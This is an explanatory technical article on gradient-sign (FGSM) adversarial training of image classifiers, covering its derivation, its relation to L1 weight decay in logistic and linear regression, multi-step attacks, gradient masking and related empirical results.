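# Gradient-sign adversarial training: how it regularises a network, and what the sign function's missing derivative does to learning

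## Adversarial examples, input gradients and gradient-sign training

Gradient-sign adversarial training is a way of making neural networks, chiefly image classifiers, more resistant to small input changes designed to cause errors. Each training step determines whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the network's error, shifts every pixel in that direction by the same small amount, and trains the network on the altered image with its original label. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the method as a way to improve resistance to attack with little computation. The paper also presented it as a regulariser, meaning that it lowered the network's error on unaltered test images.

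### Loss, parameters and two gradients

A neural network classifier takes an input x, such as the pixel values of an image, and produces a score for each possible class. Its parameters θ are the numbers that training adjusts, mostly the weights on the connections between units. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that measures how badly the network does on input x when the correct label is y. It is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. Training lowers the average loss over a set of labelled examples by gradient descent, which repeatedly computes how the loss changes with each parameter and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

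The loss has one gradient with respect to the parameters θ and another with respect to the input x. The parameter gradient is taken with the input fixed and has one entry per parameter. Training uses it to reduce the loss. The input gradient, g, is taken with the parameters fixed and has one entry per input coordinate, which gives 784 entries for an MNIST image of a handwritten digit and 3,072 for a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10. An attacker uses g to change the input so that the loss increases. Backpropagation computes both gradients by applying the chain rule backwards from the loss through the network's layers. They are easy to confuse because gradient-sign training uses both in a single step.

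In the older literature, regularisation means adding a penalty term to the loss, such as a multiple of the sum of squared weights, which limits the functions that training can reach. Kukačka, Golkov and Cremers (2017), in *Regularization for Deep Learning*, use the word more broadly for any supplementary technique that aims to improve results on the test set. Gradient-sign training clearly fits the broader sense, since it changes the data and adds no visible penalty. A derivation is needed to determine whether it also fits the narrower one.

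Kukačka and colleagues classify training on adversarial examples as regularisation through data, alongside adding Gaussian noise to the inputs. The noise is random, whereas the adversarial change is optimised to raise the network's error within hard limits. However, Opperman, Bosman and Malan (2026), in *Regularisation in neural networks*, tested nine common techniques on ten datasets and found that in many cases regularisation made results worse. Adversarial training was not among the nine, but the finding is a reason to consider the dataset and network behind any claim of a regularising effect.

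### Adversarial examples before 2014

An adversarial example is an input x + δ, made by adding a small, deliberately chosen perturbation δ to a correctly classified input x, that the network misclassifies although the true label has not changed. The term spread after Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported such examples for deep image classifiers in 2013, but Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, trace the idea to work on spam filters from 2004. A linear spam filter gives each word a weight and adds the weights up. A spammer can therefore misspell the words that count most heavily as spam and add words that count as innocent, starting with the largest weights to change as few words as possible. Also in 2004, Dalvi and colleagues proposed defending against such attacks by repeatedly simulating them and retraining the filter on the results. Biggio and Roli see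 little difference between this defence and the later adversarial training of deep networks.

A link between this kind of training and regularisation also predates deep learning. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, studied a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. They proved that minimising its worst-case training error when an adversary can disturb the data within a bound is the same problem as minimising its ordinary training error plus the standard penalty, a norm of its weights. Their theorem covers disturbances that share one budget across the whole training set. Gradient-sign training gives every example the full budget, a case they set aside as too conservative, so the result strongly suggests a similar link in deep networks but does not prove one.

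By 2013 attacks had extended beyond linear models. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared in 2013) describes attacks on support vector machines and small neural networks that use gradient descent on the classifier's score. The algorithm moved a malicious sample step by step towards the "legitimate" side. Whenever the sample went beyond a maximum distance from the original, the algorithm projected it back onto the boundary of the allowed region. The paper showed that detectors of malicious PDF files were easy to evade this way.

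Szegedy and colleagues reached a similar result with a different aim. According to Biggio and Roli, they wanted to see what image networks had learned, so they looked for the smallest change to an image that would flip a network's answer. They expected visible changes to the object or its background, but the changes were almost imperceptible. They also trained networks on a mixture of clean and adversarial images and found that this regularised the networks somewhat.

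Training on adversarial examples took a lot of computation. Szegedy and colleagues found their examples with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that improves a solution over many iterations, and training required a new search for image after image. Goodfellow and colleagues say this was part of the reason no one had shown that the method improved on dropout, the standard regulariser at the time, which switches off random units during training.

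### The budget and the attack

The 2014 method replaced the search with a formula that depends on how one measures the size of a perturbation. The max norm of a vector is its largest absolute coordinate, and the L1 norm is the sum of its absolute coordinates. For the vector (0.02, −0.5, 0.001), the max norm is 0.5 and the L1 norm is 0.521. Each norm is the dual of the other. This means that the largest value of the dot product g·δ, over all δ with max norm at most 1, is the L1 norm of g, and the same holds with the norms exchanged.

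The perturbation budget ε is the largest change that the attacker may make to any one coordinate, so the allowed perturbations are those with max norm at most ε. They form a box around x. The gradient-sign attack, which its inventors called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), is

δ = ε·sign(g),

where sign replaces each positive entry of g by +1, each negative entry by −1, and zero by 0. If g is the vector above and ε is 0.1, then δ is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1). The third coordinate moves as far as the second even though the loss is five hundred times less sensitive to it. This goes to a corner of the box, and, as long as the loss is close to linear inside the box, no other point in it does more harm. One backward pass suffices to compute it.

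Szegedy and colleagues had looked for the smallest change that causes an error, whereas the gradient-sign attack fixes the size of the change and is designed to do the most harm at that size. Biggio and Roli argue that the second approach is the right one for judging security, since a real attacker who can change the input further has no reason to stop just past the decision boundary.

The budget ε has to be small enough that the true label doesn't change. On MNIST, with pixel values between 0 and 1, Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.25. This is a large change, but the digits stay legible because the images are almost pure black and white. Budgets for photographs are far smaller. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust classifiers, fixes ε at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a large photograph collection. These are eight and four of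 the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The problem becomes meaningless when the budget exceeds 0.5, because an attacker can then turn any image into a uniform grey square.

A stronger attack takes several smaller steps. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) introduced the basic version for deep networks. The attack moves x a short distance along the sign of the input gradient, clips the result to stay inside the box, recomputes the gradient at the new point, and repeats. This multi-step attack is now usually called PGD (projected gradient descent), and it often starts from a random point in the box. Because it recomputes the gradient at each step, it can follow a curved loss surface, which a single step cannot.

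### Clean and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is ideally the share that it classifies correctly under every perturbation in the box, but computing that is intractable in general. In practice, researchers run an attack and report the share of inputs still classified correctly. Croce and colleagues point out that this figure is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because the attack may miss a damaging perturbation. Since the figure depends on the attack used, it is hard to interpret unless the attack is named.

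Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, supply figures that show how much the choice matters. An ordinary MNIST network of theirs had a clean accuracy of 99.2%, which fell to 6.4% under the gradient-sign attack with ε = 0.3. They also trained a CIFAR-10 network against a multi-step attack with a budget of 8/255. The same network, with the same budget, looked more or less robust depending on the attack:

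| Attack on the CIFAR-10 network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 87.3% |
| Gradient-sign attack, one step | 56.1% |
| Multi-step attack, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| Multi-step attack, 20 steps | 45.8% |

Robustness has improved since then but is still incomplete. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a comparison of 186 adversarially trained models, lists the most robust CIFAR-10 model at this budget with 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of four attacks. The best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5% on clean images. So adversarial training as now practised, mostly with stronger attacks and larger budgets relative to the difficulty of the task, tends to reduce clean accuracy. In the 2014 report, however, adversarial training improved accuracy on MNIST, and any account of the regularising effect has to be consistent with both results.

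### The 2014 objective and one training step

Goodfellow and colleagues trained on the clean input and the attacked input together. For each example they minimised

αL(θ, x, y) + (1 − α)L(θ, x + ε·sign(g), y),

with α = 0.5, so that the two losses counted equally. They chose that value as a first guess and, since it worked, did not try others. One training step then runs as follows (in practice on a batch of examples at a time):

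1. Run the network forward on x and compute the loss L(θ, x, y).
2. Run backpropagation from the loss all the way back to the input, which gives g.
3. Take the sign of each entry of g, multiply by ε, and add the result to x.
4. Run the network forward on this new input, with the original label y, and compute the second loss.
5. Average the two losses and run backpropagation to the parameters, which gives the parameter gradient.
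6. Move the parameters a small distance against that gradient.

The next training step starts from the updated parameters and generates new adversarial examples against the current network. The first backward pass can compute the clean half of the parameter gradient along with g, so the whole step takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training. Training on a seven-step attack takes about eight times as much as ordinary training, and this difference is the main reason researchers are still interested in single-step methods.

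The perturbation ε·sign(g) depends on the parameters θ through g, so changing θ would also change the attack. Backpropagation in the fifth step nevertheless treats the perturbation as a constant added to the image.

### The goal that the single step approximates

The 2014 paper already described its procedure as minimising the worst-case error under an adversary. Mądry and colleagues made that description the starting point and wrote the goal as a min-max problem:

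minimise over θ the average, over examples (x, y), of max L(θ, x + δ, y), where the maximum runs over all δ with max norm at most ε.

The inner maximisation is the attacker's search for the worst perturbation in the box. The trainer then chooses parameters that make this worst-case loss as small as possible, which is the outer minimisation. Formulations of this kind go back to Abraham Wald's work in statistics in the first half of the twentieth century. They are appealing because if the inner maximum is small for an example, no perturbation in the box can fool the network on it, whatever method the attacker uses.

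Gradient-sign training approximates this goal by replacing the inner maximum with the result of one step. The replacement is exact if the loss is linear across the box, and it becomes less accurate as the loss curves more or the box grows. The clean half of the 2014 objective is a further departure, since the min-max problem has no such term. Mądry and colleagues found that the single step often lands close to the multi-step attack's result when the budget is small. With a large budget, they could train networks that handled the single step well but had no resistance to the multi-step attack.

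Two questions about the method remain. The first is why it regularises the network, since the objective contains no penalty on the weights and the error falls on unattacked test images. The second is how the sign function affects learning. The function is flat everywhere except at zero, where it jumps, so its derivative is zero or undefined, and gradient descent gets no information from it about how the attack would shift as the parameters change. Goodfellow and colleagues noted this briefly but did not work out whether losing this information seriously harms training.

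## What taking the sign does to the attack

The gradient-sign attack approximately solves the inner maximisation. Goodfellow and colleagues derived it by replacing the loss with its linear approximation at x, for which the worst perturbation in the box can be found exactly.

### Deriving the perturbation

For a small δ,

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g·δ,

where g is the input gradient. The first term does not depend on δ, so the attacker only has to maximise the dot product g·δ = g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ. The budget limits each coordinate separately, which means that the attacker can choose each δᵢ without regard to the others. The largest possible value of gᵢδᵢ is ε|gᵢ|, and the attacker reaches it by giving δᵢ the size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. (If gᵢ is zero, every choice does equally well, and the sign function leaves that coordinate alone.) Making this choice for every coordinate gives

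δ = ε·sign(g), with a gain of g·δ = ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|).

The gain is the budget times the L1 norm of g, and this is also the quantity that training on the attack penalises.

The attack uses the sign of the gradient because of the norm that limits δ. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) gives the general rule that, to first order, the best attack of size ε in any norm raises the loss by ε times the dual norm of g. If the Euclidean length of δ were limited, the best perturbation would point along g, and if the sum of the absolute changes were limited, it would change only the coordinate with the largest gradient in absolute value.

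How well this describes a real network depends on how linear its loss is. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are close to linear because designers choose components that are easy to train, such as rectified linear units, which pass positive inputs through unchanged and output zero otherwise. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, their attack made a maxout network, in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions, misclassify 89.4% of test images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The slope at x was evidently still informative a long way from x, but the result does not show that the sign step was the worst perturbation in the box.

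Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the approximation more directly. They trained many CIFAR-10 networks by several methods and found that the average L1 norm of g almost determined a network's vulnerability to a multi-step attack, regardless of training method. However, the attack could change each pixel by at most 0.5% of its range, or about 1.3 on the 0–255 brightness scale. The standard CIFAR-10 limit is 8, so the experiment supports the linear approximation only fairly close to x.

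### Sign, scaled gradient and random noise

Suppose an input has three coordinates, with gradient g = (0.3, −0.2, 0.05) and ε = 0.1. One alternative to the sign step is to rescale g until its largest entry is 0.1. Another is to move each coordinate by +0.1 or −0.1 at random.

| Perturbation | δ | First-order gain in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of the gradient | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 0.055 |
| Gradient rescaled to max norm 0.1 | (0.1, −0.067, 0.017) | 0.044 |
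| Random ±0.1 | any of eight corners of the box | 0 on average |

The rescaled gradient raises the loss less than the signed gradient does because it changes the second and third coordinates by less than the allowed amount. Random noise changes every coordinate by the full amount, but the effects of those changes on the loss tend to cancel.

Random sign noise has a one in eight chance of hitting the worst corner when there are three coordinates, but a negligible chance when there are hundreds. Random signs typically change the loss by ε times the Euclidean norm of g, whereas the sign attack increases it by ε times the L1 norm. If all n entries of g have the same magnitude, the attack's effect is √n times larger, which is 28 times for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image.

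Training on random noise protects a network much less than training on the attack does. As a control, Goodfellow and colleagues trained one maxout network with random ±ε noise on each pixel and another with noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε. The gradient-sign attack still produced error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% on these networks, about the same as the 89.4% for a network trained without noise. Gradient-sign training reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

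### Why many small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues used the same arithmetic to explain why adversarial examples exist. A linear unit multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have mean absolute size m, shifting every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the output by εmn. With 784 inputs, m = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the output rises by 3.9, although each input contributes only a tiny part of that. The effect on the output grows in proportion to n, while the max norm of the perturbation stays at ε.

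This holds only if m stays fixed as n grows, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues pointed out that it doesn't. Designers usually initialise a unit's weights with a variance inversely proportional to its number of inputs, so that signals stay roughly the same size as they pass through the layers. The typical weight then shrinks like 1/√n, so the shift εmn grows like ε·n/√n = ε√n. Doubling the width and height of an image quadruples the number of pixels, so its vulnerability should double rather than quadruple, as the original argument implied.

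They proved the square-root law for a broad class of networks with rectified linear units, fully connected or convolutional, at initialisation. The proof does not carry over to trained networks, whose weights are no longer independent, so they tested those by experiment. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying adjacent pixels, and trained similar networks at each size. The average L1 norm of g grew in proportion to √n, and vulnerability rose with it, while clean accuracy stayed the same. Copying pixels adds no information to an image, so the growth seems to come from the classifier rather than the data. Multi-step adversarial training weakened the growth and, when strong enough, removed it, though by then accuracy had begun to fall.

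### Does the sign point the wrong way?

Cheng, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods*, object that discarding the sizes of g's entries biases the attack away from the true gradient. In their two-dimensional example, the gradient is (0.5, 0.1) and the sign step points along (1, 1), which is 33.7 degrees off. In general, the cosine of the angle is the L1 norm of g divided by the product of √n and its Euclidean norm. The angle is 29 degrees for the three-coordinate example above, and about 37 degrees for a long gradient whose entries follow a bell curve centred on zero. *Adaptive Perturbation for Adversarial Attack* (2021) similarly criticises the inaccurate directions, but also notes that the sign makes the fullest use of a max-norm budget. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on vision systems, describes several methods that drop the sign because of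 this inaccuracy.

The gradient is the direction in which the loss increases fastest only when distance is Euclidean. Under the max norm, that direction is the sign of the gradient. In *Adversarial flows*, Weigand, Roith and Burger (2024) extend this to the multi-step attack. They prove, under certain assumptions, that the attack's path approaches a curve as its steps shrink. Along this curve, the loss rises as fast as possible for a point with limited max-norm speed.

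Cheng and colleagues reach their conclusion by comparing steps of equal Euclidean length. In the three-coordinate example, a step along g of the same length as the sign step would gain 0.063, compared with 0.055 for the sign step. But it would move the first coordinate by 0.143, exceeding the budget of 0.1. Clipping that coordinate to 0.1 reduces the gain to 0.050, less than that of the sign step. Their argument is stronger over many small steps, where most coordinates are still far from the limit.

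Their experimental gains also concern a different goal, which is fooling a network other than the one used to compute the attack. They computed a ten-step attack on the image classifier Inception v3, and it fooled that network every time, with or without the sign. When they applied the resulting images to another network, Inception v4, dropping the sign raised the success rate from 29.4% to 41.9%. This matters to an attacker who cannot inspect the target, but adversarial training always has access to the network it attacks, so the result has little bearing on it.

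*Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues, 2020) compared four attacks on ImageNet photographs, giving every step the same sum of absolute pixel changes. Taking the sign was the slowest, needing 116 steps on average to produce a chosen wrong answer, against 55 for the plain gradient. The choice of measure matters here too, because spreading the change evenly across pixels, as the sign does, is inefficient when that sum is fixed. The sign's perturbations were much smaller in the max norm.

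A fairer comparison holds the max norm fixed. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Rethinking PGD Attack*, using seven-step attacks on a robust CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255 and tuning the step size for each method. The attack reduced accuracy to 43.19% with the sign and to 44.54% with the plain gradient. With the sign, 86.9% of pixels ended at the limit of their allowed change, and without it 59.1% did.

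Yang and colleagues then made better use of the magnitudes. Their version keeps a hidden copy of the perturbation that can grow past the limit, and clips only what it adds to the image. It reduced accuracy to 42.88%. The discarded magnitudes are therefore useful when an attack takes several steps over a curved loss, but in this test using them improved the attack by only about 0.3 percentage points. For a single step on a locally linear loss, the derivation shows that taking the sign is already optimal.

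### Small gradients, full-sized moves

The sign step is optimal for the attacker, but it changes a coordinate by the full budget even when the gradient there is tiny. In the three-coordinate example, the third coordinate uses its full budget but contributes only 0.005 of the 0.055 gain. If its gradient were 0.001 instead of 0.05, a small change in the network's parameters could take it to −0.001. The attack on that coordinate would then jump from +0.1 to −0.1, the largest change the budget allows, although the attacker barely benefits from either choice. A gradient this small may be mostly noise, which the sign function turns into a full-sized change to the input.

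Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues (2021) argue in *ZeroGrad* that such jumps help cause catastrophic overfitting, the sudden collapse of robustness to multi-step attacks that can occur in single-step training. Robust networks tend to have sparser input gradients, so more entries lie near zero late in training. The researchers trained a CIFAR-10 network with single-step attacks and measured how much the perturbations for the same batch of images changed from one epoch (a full pass through the training data) to the next. The change rose sharply just as robustness collapsed. When they set the smallest 35% of each image's gradient entries to zero, this rise disappeared. The result fits their explanation, but the timing alone doesn't show which came first, because a network collapsing for another reason would also have rapidly changing gradients.

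Some methods for stabilising single-step training drop small or fragile coordinates from the attack. Dropping small entries weakens the attack only slightly. If a fraction q of the n gradient entries have absolute value at most t, setting them to zero lowers the first-order gain by at most εnqt. Golgooni and colleagues call a coordinate fragile if its gradient easily changes sign as the input moves within the box, and they note that some small entries keep the same sign throughout.

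### Gradients that round to zero

The sign function discards magnitude, so the attack should work however small the gradient is. A gradient entry of 10⁻²⁰ has the same sign as an entry of 1. But if the computer rounds an entry to exactly zero, its sign is also zero, and the attack leaves the corresponding input entry unchanged.

Confident networks are prone to this. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the input gradient of the cross-entropy loss as

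g = (p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ, summed over the wrong classes i.

Here z is the logits, the class scores that softmax turns into probabilities p, and ∇ is the derivative with respect to the input. When the network gives the correct class a probability near 1, p_y − 1 and every other pᵢ are near zero, so g is too.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers that detect filled-in bubbles on ballots, traces the rounding. For one image of a mark, the two logits were 49.2 and −48.6. The probability of the wrong class should have been about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, which is below the normal range of 32-bit numbers. The softmax returned exactly 1 and 0, which made every coefficient in the formula zero. A similar image with logits of 18.5 and −18.1 still gave a usable gradient.

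This was common in the study. On one undefended network, the gradient was exactly zero at the first step for all 500 marks and all 500 blank bubbles tested. A multi-step attack on the cross-entropy loss left that network's accuracy at 100% even at ε = 255/255, which lets the attacker set each pixel to any value. An attack on the difference between the logits, which avoids the softmax, reduced accuracy to zero at the same ε.

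The same problem once made a defence look much better than it was. Defensive distillation trains a network with its logits divided by a large constant T, called the temperature, and removes the division afterwards. Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that on MNIST the defence cut the success rate of the gradient-sign attack from 88.03% to under 1.5%. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, found that distillation with T = 100 had made the logits roughly a hundred times larger, so most gradients rounded to zero. Their own attacks, which used the logits directly, succeeded every time. Restoring the division by T made the older L-BFGS attack work again, but not the gradient-sign attack, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

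In other cases rescaling does work. Croce and Hein took a defended CIFAR-10 network for which almost every entry of g was zero and divided its logits by a constant. This left the network's decisions unchanged but restored the gradients, revealing that the network was much less robust than it had seemed. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) set the divisor separately for each input, according to the gap between its two largest logits. They also show that rounding can distort a gradient before it vanishes. In a sign-based attack, an error larger than the entry itself can reverse the step in that coordinate.

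A zero gradient during evaluation causes gradient masking, in which attacks fail even though damaging perturbations still exist. During gradient-sign training, the attack leaves the input unchanged when the gradient is zero, so both terms of the 2014 objective train the network on the same image.

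## The exact case of logistic regression

For two-class logistic regression, the gradient-sign attack finds the worst perturbation in the box exactly, however large the budget. The loss under attack therefore has a closed form, so we can compare adversarial training directly with L1 weight decay, a standard regulariser that adds a multiple of the weights' L1 norm to the loss.

### The loss under attack

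Logistic regression passes the output of a single linear unit through the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). With weights w, an added constant b, and labels y = 1 and y = −1, the model's probability for label 1 is σ(w·x + b). The cross-entropy loss is

L = ζ(−m), with m = y(w·x + b) and ζ(z) = log(1 + exp z).

The number m is the margin. It is positive when the model classifies x correctly, and the loss falls as it grows.

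Differentiating the loss with respect to x gives g = −yσ(−m)w. The logistic function is always positive, so sign(g) = −y·sign(w), and the attack is δ = −εy·sign(w). It changes the margin by y(w·δ) = −ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the L1 norm of w. The loss under attack is therefore

ζ(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)).

No perturbation in the box raises the loss more than the gradient-sign step. The margin is linear in x, so it can fall by at most ε‖w‖₁, and a lower margin always means a higher loss. The loss is curved, but its gradient has the same signs everywhere, so a multi-step attack would end at the same corner of the box.

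Goodfellow and colleagues printed this loss as ζ(y(ε‖w‖₁ − w·x − b)), where the label y multiplies every term, including ε‖w‖₁. This is correct for y = 1, but for y = −1 the perturbation helps the model and lowers the loss. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, traced the error to a label missing from the sign of the gradient and gave the corrected loss. A theorem by Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, confirms the corrected form for any convex loss that never rises with the margin.

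### A penalty inside the loss

L1 weight decay minimises ζ(−m) + λ‖w‖₁, where the coefficient λ is fixed. Adversarial training instead subtracts ε‖w‖₁ from the margin, inside ζ, which gives the attacked margin m′ = m − ε‖w‖₁. Differentiating the loss with respect to ‖w‖₁ gives εσ(−m′), which lies between 0 and ε. This is the example's effective L1 coefficient, which determines how hard the penalty pushes the weights towards zero.

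For w = (2, −1, 0.5), b = 0 and ε = 0.25, the L1 norm of w is 3.5, so the attack lowers every margin by 0.875. The top row of the table below shows the input x = (1, 0, 1) with label 1, and another row shows the same input with all the weights doubled. The other two rows use the original weights on examples that the model handles badly.

| Example | Margin | Attacked margin | Loss | Attacked loss | Effective L1 coefficient |
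|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = (1, 0, 1), y = 1 | 2.5 | 1.625 | 0.079 | 0.180 | 0.041 |
| The same, weights doubled | 5 | 3.25 | 0.007 | 0.038 | 0.009 |
| x = (0, 0, 1), y = 1 | 0.5 | −0.375 | 0.474 | 0.898 | 0.148 |
| x = (1, 0, 0), y = −1 | −2 | −2.875 | 2.127 | 2.930 | 0.237 |

Doubling the weights doubles the L1 norm but cuts the effective coefficient to less than a quarter of its value, and the attacked loss falls. With weight decay at a fixed λ of 0.041, the same doubling would raise the total loss from 0.223 to 0.295. Weight decay therefore limits the size of the weights even when the model already classifies the example safely, whereas adversarial training does not.

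Dividing the margin by ‖w‖₁ gives d, the smallest change per coordinate that would bring x to the decision boundary, which is negative if x is already on the wrong side. The attacked margin is then ‖w‖₁(d − ε). Doubling w and b leaves d unchanged, at about 0.71 in the top two rows. Scaling up w and b therefore lowers the attacked loss if d exceeds ε and raises it if d is less than ε. If a model can achieve d > ε on every training example, scaling up w and b can make the adversarial loss arbitrarily small, so the penalty affects where the boundary goes but doesn't limit the model's confidence.

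The penalty hardly fades for examples with poor margins. When z is large, ζ(z) is close to z, so the attacked loss is close to ε‖w‖₁ − m, which includes L1 weight decay at the full coefficient ε. A model too simple to separate the classes has many such examples, so the pressure to shrink its weights is strongest when it already fits the data badly, and its predictions become even less decisive. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that adversarial training worsens underfitting in this case, but they regarded L1 weight decay as more pessimistic because it keeps penalising a model whose margins are good.

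### The 2014 comparison with weight decay

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also compares adversarial training with L1 weight decay on a deep network, a maxout network trained on MNIST. Adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25. With L1 weight decay on the first layer, even a coefficient of 0.0025 was too large, and the network got stuck with over 5% error on the training set. Smaller coefficients let the network train but did not regularise it.

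The evidence is thin. Galloway and colleagues object that it consists of one figure from one trial, on a network whose architecture and depth the 2014 paper didn't report for this test. It is also unclear whether the network was trained with weight decay alone or with adversarial training as well, and for how long.

Fading alone probably does not explain a hundredfold difference between the two coefficients. In logistic regression, every misclassified attacked example has an effective coefficient of at least ε/2, or 0.125. If the same bound held for the maxout network, its 17.9% error rate under attack after adversarial training would mean an average coefficient of at least 0.022. That is about nine times the coefficient that stopped the network from training.

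The remaining explanation is that weight decay overestimates what an attacker can do when a model has more than one output. A softmax classifier has a separate weight vector for each class, and a single perturbation of the input affects all the class scores. L1 decay adds up the vectors' norms as if an attacker could perturb each score independently. Suppose a pixel has a weight of 1 for each of the ten digit classes. L1 decay penalises all ten units of weight, but changing the pixel shifts all ten scores equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

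A deep network widens the gap further. Each hidden unit in the first layer has its own weight vector, and no single perturbation can line up with all of them. Later layers may also cancel part of the change or block it. First-layer decay ignores this and charges for every weight in full, so its coefficient has to be far smaller than ε. (The penalty that the attack itself creates in a deep network depends on the input gradient, which takes such cancellation into account.)

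With three or more classes, the single step is no longer exact either, even for a linear model. Suppose the input is one number, the correct class has probability 0.5, and two rival classes have 0.4 and 0.1. Raising the input by 1 adds 1 to the first rival's score, and lowering it by 1 adds 3 to the second's. The gradient-sign step raises the input, because 0.4 × 1 exceeds 0.1 × 3. With ε = 1, this reduces the correct class's probability to 0.31, but lowering the input would have reduced it to 0.19.

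### The case for weight decay

Galloway and colleagues argue that weight decay is the sounder method. Multiplying w and b by any positive number doesn't move the decision boundary, so in their account weight decay matters because it changes the scale of the loss. Adversarial training shifts the data, moving every example the same distance towards the wrong side. A small shift enforces a wider margin, but a large one puts most of the data on the wrong side and makes training unstable.

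They tested this on the task the 2014 paper used for logistic regression, telling 3s from 7s in MNIST. The attack in the table uses ε = 0.25. The result for ordinary training comes from the 2014 paper, and the others come from Galloway and colleagues.

| Training | Error on clean images | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.6% | 99% |
| L2 decay, starting from the difference of the average digits | 4% | 59% |
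| L2 decay, random start | about 4% | 64% |
| L1 decay, random start | about 4% | 43% |
| Gradient-sign training | about 4% | about 29% |

L2 decay penalises the Euclidean norm of the weights. Weight decay makes a linear model more robust, which the 2014 paper had not tested. But at about the same clean error, gradient-sign training did better against this attack than any decay setting in the table. A much stronger L1 penalty reduced the error under attack to 25%, though Galloway and colleagues doubted that such a model would be robust in other ways.

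The experiments support the claim that the penalty does not switch off at this budget. Early in training the margins are poor, so the penalty acts at nearly full strength and the weights shrink while the training loss rises. By the time the penalty starts to fade, few non-zero weights remain. The final error rate is consistent with this account, since misclassifying 29% of attacked images implies an average effective coefficient of at least 0.036.

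They also dispute that the original label is still correct at ε = 0.25. Against a model with well-chosen weights, the attack added a visible average 3 to images of 7s and an average 7 to images of 3s, and they judged the results ambiguous even to people. If the attack makes a 7 look more like a 3, training on the altered image with its original label teaches the model an error. They suggest reducing ε as training proceeds, or setting it for each image according to its distance from the average of its class.

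Their strongest evidence concerns a different attack, which sets a small number of pixels to full brightness where the model's weights are most extreme. This attack reduced the gradient-sign-trained model to chance accuracy, while an ordinary model largely withstood it and a model trained with L2 decay was reasonably robust to both attacks. This is unsurprising given the closed form. Gradient-sign training keeps the sum of the absolute weights small, which it can do by making the model rely on a few pixels, and an attacker who may change those pixels without limit then needs only a few of them. The result is a good reason not to treat max-norm robustness as general robustness, but it does not show that weight decay protects better within the max-norm box.

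### Which weights become zero

The closed form also explains why few weights remain. The derivative of the attacked loss with respect to wⱼ is σ(−m′)(ε·sign(wⱼ) − yxⱼ), averaged over the training examples. At wⱼ = 0 the absolute value has a kink, so the penalty can offset a data term of size up to ε in either direction. A weight therefore stays at zero if the average of yxⱼ, with each example weighted by σ(−m′), lies between −ε and ε. This average measures how closely coordinate j tracks the label. If its magnitude is smaller than ε, the attacker can cancel it, and the coordinate is of no use to the model.

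A large enough budget makes every weight zero. For two classes of equal size and a model whose weights are all zero, the average of yxⱼ is half the difference between the two class means at that coordinate. If ε is at least the magnitude of this average at every coordinate, the best model ignores its input. For pixel values between 0 and 1, ε = 0.5 is always enough, and Galloway and colleagues found that training failed at that budget.

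L1 weight decay produces zeros in much the same way. In linear regression, where the label is a number and the loss is the squared error, it is known as the lasso and is widely used to select a few relevant inputs from many. Ribeiro and colleagues worked out how adversarial training compares with it. Write r for the residual, the label minus the prediction. The attacker can shift the prediction by up to ε‖w‖₁ in whichever direction makes the error larger, so the loss under attack is

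(|r| + ε‖w‖₁)² = r² + 2ε|r|‖w‖₁ + ε²‖w‖₁².

The middle term is an L1 penalty with a coefficient of 2ε|r|, which shrinks as the fit improves. The last term does not shrink as the fit improves, so scaling up the weights does not remove the penalty here.

On a dataset of 442 diabetes patients with ten measurements each, adversarial training and the lasso produced almost indistinguishable weights across a range of penalty strengths. Both methods set some weights to exactly zero. Ribeiro and colleagues proved that the two methods have the same solution, for a suitable lasso penalty λ, when the labels are positive, each input averages zero over the training set and the weights are small enough.

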